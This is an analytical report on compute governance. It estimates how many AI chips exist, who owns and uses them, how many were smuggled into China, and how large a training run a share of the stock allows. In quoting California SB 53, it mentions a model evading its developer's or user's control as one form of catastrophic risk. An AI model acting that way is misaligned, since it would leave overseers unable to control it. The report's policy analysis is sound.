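# Whether the AI chips already installed are enough for a determined actor, and what the accumulated stock means for regulation

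## The question, and the units it is asked in

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers build the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialised processors, called AI chips, which a handful of companies design and make. Most proposals would control who may buy these chips, where they are kept, or what their owners do with them. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and the European Union and California attach legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

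Export controls of this kind apply only to new chips. The industry has already sold tens of millions of H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses any chip's speed as a number of Nvidia H100s), and those chips will keep working. The question is whether a determined actor (a state, company or group willing to spend heavily and break rules to obtain a dangerous AI capability) could still build or run something dangerous if no more AI chips were sold. If so, a ban on new sales is not enough, and regulators also have to find and monitor the chips already sold. If not, controlling new production might be enough for a while, though the stock keeps growing and the answer could depend on the year the regime starts.

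### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to high-end data-centre hardware, which excludes the graphics processor in a games console. The paper estimates that AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of every kind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that took part in the work.

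One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. This is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, the model before the H100. Its peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second, so in a week at that speed it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer with fewer chips can complete the same run by taking longer: at peak speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 A100s for one week, or about a hundred for a year. Real runs take longer because no workload keeps a chip at its peak speed. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is called its utilisation.

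Chips differ considerably in speed, so a plain count of them misleads. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore converts them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. The unit also does not account for how well the chips are connected to one another, so two holdings with the same H100e figure can differ greatly in how useful they are for training a large model.

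The stock, or installed base, is all the AI chips that are usable at a given date. The flow is the number of new chips sold per quarter or year. Epoch AI counts total sales since 2022, which doesn't exactly match either definition because it includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, as well as chips that owners have since retired. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. Because sales have grown so fast, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock, and a regulatory regime that had begun two years earlier would have had far fewer chips to find.

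### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by passing a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training is the most compute-intensive part of AI development, and at the frontier it takes thousands of chips working together. Running one copy of the finished model, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips, and anyone who has the parameters can run as many copies as their chips allow.

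The question has to cover both building and running a model because an actor who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) or steals a closed one doesn't need to train anything from scratch. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that once someone has trained a system able to cause a catastrophe through inference, governments must control inference as well as training, and that this would take more invasive measures. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and they want the halt to come before that point.

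Where training ends is disputed. Developers refine a model after the main run, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would leave this work out of the count. In the cases they knew of, it usually added around 1% to the computation, and at most about 14% for a large model. The same paper cites estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Those figures are from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since taken a growing part of training budgets. Even so, a determined actor may gain more from refining somebody else's model, which takes little compute, than the FLOP total would suggest.

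### Why proposals target chips, and what a compute threshold is

The usual case for governing AI through chips compares them with the other things a developer needs. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which people can copy and send at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them governable:

- Outsiders can detect them in bulk, since a large cluster fills a data centre and draws a great deal of power.
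- A seller or a government can exclude someone from having them.
- Regulators can count them and measure their capacity.
- Very few firms make them. Some steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, while each of the dual-use products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

These properties hold much better for the flow of new chips than for the stock already installed. The small number of chipmakers gives a government no leverage over a chip sold three years ago. Excluding a user is simple at the point of sale, but afterwards somebody has to find the chip and remove or disable it. Installed chips can still be detected and counted, but this works best when they are in large, concentrated clusters, and an owner who expects inspectors has a reason to spread them out.

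Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips still matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them. This seems right as far as it goes, because ten thousand hidden chips can carry out the same training run whether the world holds twenty million chips or two hundred million. A larger total might strengthen the defence, though, depending on the threat. More computing power for defenders may help a lot against cyberattacks but rather little against a biological weapon.

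A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Three of them recur in the debate:

- 10^25 FLOP: under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this level has high-impact capabilities, and so "systemic risk".
- 10^26 operations: California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one whose training, later fine-tuning included, exceeded this level.
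- 10^24 FLOP: the treaty that the MIRI researchers propose would prohibit any training run above this level.

The European and Californian figures work as filters that pick out which companies have to publish safety plans, test their models or report incidents. In California, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Heim and Koessler defend using thresholds this way because a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. These rules would not stop an actor who has decided to break them and files no reports. The treaty threshold, by contrast, works only if nobody can train above it in secret, which depends directly on who holds the existing chips.

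Some rules limit computing speed instead of total FLOP. The US Commerce Department released an export rule on 16 November 2026 that concerns companies based in China, Russia and other listed countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to ship chips to any data centre that will give these companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Such a cap slows a training run but doesn't limit its total FLOP. Even 750 of the older A100s, running at peak speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks.

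Hardware overhang is existing computing capacity that nobody yet uses for the largest possible training run. With such an overhang, capability could jump once a limit or other obstacle goes away.

### Four questions inside one

"Do the existing chips suffice?" can mean any of the following:

1. Are there enough chips in the world?
2. Are there enough within one actor's reach?
3. Can the chips within that actor's reach work together?
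4. Is what the actor could train or run with them dangerous?

The world total is the easiest of these to estimate, but it doesn't show how much any one actor can use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An actor outside those companies, and without power over them, has to use the rest or rent. Use is also distributed differently from ownership. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the use of fewer than 4 million H100e at that date, under a quarter of what was running. So the world can have many times the computing capacity a dangerous project needs while most actors remain unable to assemble enough for one.

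Access to enough chips is not sufficient either. Training spreads a single computation over many chips that have to exchange results throughout, so developers normally put them in one place to reduce the communication overhead. A thousand chips in a thousand buildings have the same H100e figure as a thousand chips in one hall, but they may be unable to train the same model in any useful time. Inference is easier to spread out, since separate copies of a model can run without communicating.

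The chips suffice for a new training run only if the answer to all four questions is yes. Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the chips suffice, because one means the world total and the other means a particular actor's holdings.

### The number nobody has

Whether the installed chips are enough depends on how much computation a dangerous system takes, and nobody knows the FLOP level at which danger begins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about their own threshold and give it as a reason to set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler point out that a low threshold catches harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only an imperfect guide to the harm the model might cause. The California legislature found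 in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

One difficulty is that "dangerous" has no single meaning. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same two figures, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The MIRI researchers are concerned with an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could lead to human extinction. Building a model that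 poses the risk SB 53 describes could plausibly take far less computation than building the AI that concerns MIRI. Some narrow, specialised models may need so little that chip controls would not affect them, as Sastry and colleagues concede.

Existing models give some idea of the range. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and in late 2025 they counted both as near the frontier. A year later, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, in reporting Sacks's complaint that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers. That is a thousand times the treaty's 10^24, so a run of the same length and utilisation would need a thousand times as many chips. The true level could also be higher than the compute used to train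 any model so far.

The amount of compute needed to reach a dangerous level of capability also falls over time. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a given capability, improves as methods and data improve, so a given number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when such progress makes that necessary. Any estimate of the number of chips needed therefore depends on an assumed danger level and a date.

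### Who the actor is

The answer also depends on who the actor is. A major state such as the United States or China can control the data centres on its soil by law or by force, whoever owns the chips, and its intelligence services can help keep a project secret. It may therefore be able to use most of the chips in the country. A smaller state can also seize the chips on its territory, but there may be few of them, and it is less able to resist outside pressure.

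A large company may lawfully hold many chips in working clusters, with staff who know how to use them. Its weak point is that its employees might talk and a government can inspect its premises. A criminal or ideological group has no territory or existing clusters, and lack of money soon limits it. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a thousand would cost about $31 million, before buildings and power. Such a group is more likely to run or modify a model someone else trained than to train a frontier model itself.

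The MIRI researchers single out two threats to their treaty: countries that stay outside it, and covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined. Both would draw on untracked chips, meaning chips whose location and use the authorities running a regime do not know. If a regime began tomorrow and covered only new sales, nearly every existing chip would be untracked.

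## Sales and customs records: how many AI chips exist, where, and in whose hands

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips exist, because the companies that design them rarely publish how many they sell. The main public count is Epoch AI's sales database, whose researchers infer the number of chips largely from how much buyers spend on them. Customs records, court cases and companies' statements about their electricity supply give some idea of where the chips went and who uses them.

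### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing capacity in the database, and it reports its revenue every quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers start with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, subtract the part from networking equipment, and assume that 95 to 99% of the rest comes from hardware. They split the hardware revenue among the chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about each model's share, and divide each model's revenue by its average price to estimate how many were sold.

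Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If 97% of that came from hardware, and 80% of the hardware revenue came from H100s and H200s (a later H100 with more memory), buyers spent about $79 billion on these two models. At an average of $28,200 per chip, they bought 2.8 million. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026, based on a more detailed version of the same calculation, add up to 2.7 million for the calendar year 2024.

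The chip price used in this estimate is uncertain. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, and some customers buy complete servers from Nvidia, so part of the revenue pays for other components. The researchers therefore use a price range for each year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed figures that outsiders can use to check the result. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's figures would raise the world total by roughly 900,000 H100e, or about 5%. That is a small correction for a method that depends so much on press reports of prices.

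The evidence for other makers is thinner. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and an estimate of what each chip costs to produce. For Amazon, it has one disclosure of volumes, a minimum implied by some large data centres, and a few analysts' estimates. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

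For most of the 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, but the ratio varies considerably. In the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips for Nvidia's B300 and 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's TPUv7. According to a note in the data, the intervals for Huawei are "relatively unprincipled" and should not be taken too literally. The error in the world total is probably smaller than a factor of two, because the best-measured company is also by far the largest. This would not hold if the researchers misjudged several makers' prices in the same direction.

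### Chips and capacity

The last step converts chips to H100e. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, counts as 0.15 of one. In the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s and 521,000 B200s, but the B200s' combined capacity was 24 times that of the H20s.

Adding up the medians in Epoch AI's quarterly data gives about 19 million physical chips sold by the end of September 2025, with a capacity of about 16.5 million H100e. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, because many slow older chips offset a smaller number of fast new ones. Capacity is now growing faster than the number of chips. Quarterly sales rose only from about 2.5 million chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, but the capacity sold per quarter doubled from 1.9 to 3.9 million H100e, almost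 entirely because the chips were faster.

This slightly helps anyone who would have to find the chips, because the number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing capacity. It also means that each new chip that goes missing accounts for more capacity than an older one would.

### The total, and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips took one quarter to go into use, and about 12 million if they took two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 this had come down to weeks. A two-quarter lag is still possible, because Nvidia may book a sale before the eventual operator receives anything, for example when a server manufacturer buys the chips.

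The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. Adding up the quarterly medians gives about 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024, and sales in 2025 added about 13 million. Quarterly sales grew more slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity sold per quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. An earlier estimate of 3.3 times a year, still cited, covers the period since 2022 and so includes that surge.

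The stock can grow faster than sales for a while because it starts from a low base. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate approaches theirs, and this seems to be happening. Epoch AI's page of current findings, *AI chips*, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

The figure of 20 million is now almost a year old, but these rates allow a rough update. Multiplying the 16.5 million H100e sold by September 2025 by 2.6 gives about 43 million a year later. If sales in 2026 are instead estimated at 2.5 times those of 2025, about 33 million H100e will be sold during the year, and the total will pass 50 million by its end. Both calculations use the same underlying data, so their agreement is weak evidence for either, and neither is a substitute for Epoch AI's count, last updated on 24 November 2026. Broadcom's recent sales are consistent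 with these rates. It shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100e, up from about 0.8 million H100e a year earlier.

This pace may not last. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Spending is a more basic limit. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that rapid growth after 2026 is not guaranteed.

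Long extrapolations are also very sensitive to their starting date. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter of press excerpts, quotes a New York Times article of July 2026 that put the stock at about 20 million chips "today" and forecast 200 million by the end of 2028, assuming the stock doubles every nine months. But the 20 million figure is for the end of 2025, and the same growth rate from that date gives more than 300 million by the end of 2028.

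H100e may also understate how fast the capacity to run finished models is growing, because the unit measures only arithmetic. A second measure from Epoch AI, which includes memory and the links between chips, suggests that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### A forecast made in April 2025

Forecasters of AI progress have relied on estimates of the same stock, and one of these estimates is now old enough to check. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, put the stock at 10 million H100e in the spring of 2025 and projected 100 million by the end of 2027. He assumed that each year chip efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.35 and chip production by a factor of 1.65, for a combined factor of about 2.25.

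| End of year | Epoch AI, sold to date (H100e) | Dean, available (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 6.9 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | about 20 million | 18 million (forecast) |
| 2026 | about 53 million (extrapolated) | 40 million (forecast) |
| 2027 | – | 100 million (forecast) |

The middle column's figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly medians. Dean defines the H100-equivalent by processing performance, the number of operations multiplied by their length in bits. For most chips, however, the two definitions give about the same ratio.

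On this comparison, Dean's forecast was slightly too low for 2025. His starting figure of 10 million for March 2025 almost exactly matches Epoch AI's figures, which add up to 9.6 million, but the stock roughly tripled in 2025 and he expected it to double. If the extrapolation for 2026 is about right, sales in 2027 need to be only 1.4 times those of 2026 for the total to reach 100 million on schedule. The forecast looked aggressive when Dean published it, but it will now prove too high only if growth slows markedly.

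### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it had roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 4 million after allowing for installation. Meta owned about 2.3 million. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The share held by the five large American technology companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

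These companies rent out much of the hardware they own, so a list of owners does not reliably show who is training or running which models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Google says it gives about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta was using about half of its capacity for recommendation systems, which choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

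Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each of five leading American developers had the use of in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
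| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The researchers converted this to chips using the power draw of Nvidia's servers. As a check, they divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16 billion by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer. For xAI, they used what they know about its two data centres in Memphis. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips, so their intervals are wide.

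The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's operating capacity if 16 million H100e were running and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five together probably used less than half is therefore well supported if we assume the shorter installation lag, but only about as likely to be true as false if we assume the longer one. The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add around a quarter to those two companies' totals.

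About 6 to 10 million H100e were thus running outside the leading laboratories. Their likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and people who build systems for images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations. But the chips' previous use would matter little to a government that could commandeer data centres.

A chip can also change users without moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The chips stayed in Memphis under the same owner, so neither a sales record nor an ownership register would show that another company had taken them over. A regulator that wants to know what the chips are doing also needs the rental contracts.

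The leading laboratories' share will probably rise. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. A few well-known users would then hold most of the world's capacity, which would make monitoring simpler. It would also give those users, or a state that took control of them, far more computing power.

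### Which countries the chips are in

Epoch AI's import database, made public in October 2026, combines customs records with domestic production figures. It indicates that about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the same shares apply to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 14 million would be in the United States, 2 million in China, and fewer than 4 million in all other countries combined.

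Other estimates also put China's share of the world's AI computing power close to 10%. Chip Briefing's excerpt from the New York Times cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they use abroad. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, brings the total to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. The same newsletter quotes the Wall Street Journal on an estimate by Bernstein, a research firm, that China had about 14% as much AI computing power as America in 2025. Since America has about 72% of the world total, that gives China about 10%.

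Customs records cover only declared goods, and two countries' records of the same trade can differ widely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Given a sixfold discrepancy like this, a small importer's estimated share of the world's capacity could easily be off by some percentage points. The finding that the United States has most of that capacity is more secure, since it would hold even if the estimate were off by several million H100e.

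A chip's location determines which government could physically reach it, but its owner and user may be in other countries. Chinese companies lawfully rent capacity abroad, and Dean assumed in 2025 that Chinese users took about half of the capacity in the smaller markets, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Capacity rented abroad is more precarious than capacity at home because the host government can inspect or shut down the site and the owner can end the contract.

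China is the only country outside the American supply chain that produces AI chips in quantity. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 totaled about 700,000 H100e in Epoch AI's quarterly data, which would be well over half of what Chinese companies legally held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. If the United States halted chip sales to China, China's stock would therefore keep growing, but more slowly than in the recent past.

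### Smuggled chips

The sales database's world total includes most smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody and booked the revenue. But the records list them under a buyer or country that no longer has them.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives the best-known early estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024, at 140,000 (90% interval 20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this through 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has since raised the central figure to 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The three sources give fairly similar estimates of the number of chips. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that a larger share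 of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models.

The 2026 study estimates the same quantity in two ways. The first starts from reported cases of chips leaving lawful channels, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of these cases make up nearly 90% of the capacity. Many of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the researchers discount the total. They then scale it up to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second estimate follows the CNAS method, multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

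The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both rely on guesses. For the first, the researchers assume that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips have been discovered, with a middle value of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, the same reported cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips as at 80%. The second estimate depends on how many sellers a few journalists could count, and on volumes that could range from a few hundred chips a year to many thousands.

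Malaysia's trade figures give a partial check on the total number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's researchers consider the gap in those figures consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That sum would buy about 90,000 to 170,000 H100 equivalents, at about $35,000 per chip in an H100 server or a little under $50,000 per chip in a Blackwell rack. This is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand if other routes carried a similar amount. The Malaysian estimate cannot be added to the reported cases, because some of the same chips may appear in both.

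The central estimate of smuggled computing capacity is about 3% of the world's stock, which matches xAI's entire capacity at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing capacity. The figures also suggest that a future regime could miss many chips. Hundreds of thousands of H100e seem to have been smuggled despite US efforts to stop them, although the United States had much weaker inspection powers than a treaty might provide.

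### What the count leaves out

Some of the database's omissions are small. It begins in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, and it leaves out Nvidia's older chips. But it records sales of only about 280,000 H100e for 2022, and sales in earlier years were presumably smaller. Dean's figures imply around 2 million H100e from before 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Its $11.3 billion of computing sales in the fiscal year to January 2023 correspond to fewer than 300,000 H100e. Even if Dean were right, the chips from before 2023 would be 10% of the total at the end of 2025, and less than half that share a year later.

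Epoch AI also leaves out the smaller makers, but the six companies it covers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese firm Cambricon) account for the large majority of the world's capacity. Its count still includes retired chips, which makes the total too high, but the error should be small while most of the chips are this new.

Gaming cards are a more serious gap. Some AI practitioners use Nvidia's consumer graphics processors, but the database excludes all of them. Revenue gives only a loose idea of how many there are. Nvidia's data-centre division has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024, which leaves less than a fifth for gaming cards and everything else. But consumer cards are far cheaper than AI chips, so the same revenue represents many more of them.

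These cards could still have a large combined capacity on paper. For example, 100 million cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would add 10 million H100e, half of what AI chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The number of cards and their speed are round-number assumptions, and the calculation does not address whether anyone could gather the cards or train a large model on them. But the commonly cited total of 20 million H100e counts only data-centre chips, so it is not an upper limit on the world's computing power.

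### How much lies outside large data centres

The sales, ownership and customs figures show which company or country has the chips, but seldom which building they are in. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a short news brief, reports that Epoch AI's databases of known sites and clusters cover only 10 to 20% of global capacity. Most of the remaining 80 to 90% must be in the data centres of the large cloud companies, which know where their chips are but have not published a list.

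Ownership figures give a rough bound on how many chips may be in small installations. The five largest owners held 71% of the 20 million H100e, which leaves 5.8 million. Subtracting xAI's 0.6 million, the 1.16 million that Chinese companies held legally and 0.66 million for smuggled chips leaves about 3.4 million H100e with everybody else. This remainder includes CoreWeave and similar companies, which operate large data centres, as well as universities, governments and ordinary firms with a few racks each. Small installations must hold some fraction of it, plus an unknown part of the Chinese and smuggled chips. Their total could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand to several million H100e and still fit these figures.

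The evidence on smuggling suggests that small holdings are common in at least one market. Epoch AI cites a 2024 New York Times investigation in which one Chinese vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. But the largest reported cases involve tens of thousands of chips, and those buyers may well have put them in large data centres.

If 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and only 12 to 16 million were running, the other 4 to 8 million were with manufacturers, in transit or waiting for installation. These chips draw no power, so inspectors could not find them by looking for heavy electricity use. They should be easier to trace through sales records, since the sales are recent and the buyers are mostly large companies expecting delivery.

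The uncertainty looks modest as a share of the total stock but very large compared with any single project. Inspectors who had located 99% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 would still have been missing 200,000 H100 equivalents. That is twice what Colossus 1 had when it became the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

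## Compute arithmetic: how large a training run a share of the installed chips allows

Twenty million H100e is far more hardware than anyone is known to have used to train a single AI model. Many people infer that halting chip sales would come too late to stop a dangerous project. This scale argument has three premises:

1. The stock of AI chips is vast.
2. The largest known training runs used a tiny part of it.
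3. A determined actor can get hold of a part that size and make it work as one machine.

If all three premises are true, the actor could repeat the largest known runs without any new chips. Sales records support the first premise and simple arithmetic supports the second. The conclusion depends mostly on the third, which may be true of some actors and not others. To conclude that the actor could build something dangerous, we also have to assume that a run of that size would be enough.

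After US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in 2026 to ban the construction of new AI data centres, some commentators online made a much stronger claim, that the world already has enough chips for AI far beyond human ability. They argued that even a worldwide halt to chip production would delay such AI by only a few years, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Others replied that a single data centre might be enough for somebody who already knew how to build a superintelligence, but that finding out how takes a great many experiments, which also need chips.

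Scher and colleagues at MIRI also disagree with the strong version, but only in part. They believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had put it into effect in late 2025. But the treaty also has governments locate existing chips, monitor their use and restrict research on better algorithms, so they evidently don't think a halt to new chips would be enough.

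We can calculate which past models an actor with a given number of chips could have trained, but that doesn't settle this dispute, because nobody knows how many FLOP a superhuman system would take.

### The formula and three past training runs

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration in seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one H100 therefore performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Dividing the total FLOP needed to train a model by this figure gives the number of H100s needed to train it in 90 days.

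| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Share of 20 million | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the MIRI treaty | 10^24 | 320 | 0.002% | $1–2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 0.005% | $3–7 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,800 | 0.03% | $22–44 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 0.8% | $0.5–1 billion |

The costs are based on an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Prices have since risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

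The GPT-4 figure can be checked against leaked data about the actual run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. A total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of about 33%, below the 40% assumed in the table.

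The figure for Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, is much less certain. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest that it knows of, but warns that the estimate relies largely on xAI's often vague public statements. If the true total were twice the estimate, the run would still have needed less than 2% of the stock.

The second premise holds by a wide margin for every model in the table, but the margin is shrinking because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the stock. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the stock grows about 2.6-fold. Grok 4 would have taken about 1.3% of the 12.6 million H100e sold by the middle of 2025. If both trends continued for a year, the largest run would take about 2.5% of the stock.

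### How far the answer moves

The table's assumptions are only one plausible set. Changing them has the following effect on the number of H100s needed for a run of GPT-4's size:

| Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 6,800 |
| Utilisation of 15% | 18,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 4,500 |
| 30 days | 20,000 |
| One year | 1,700 |
| Utilisation of 15% and 30 days | 54,000 |
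| 8-bit numbers and one year | 1,100 |

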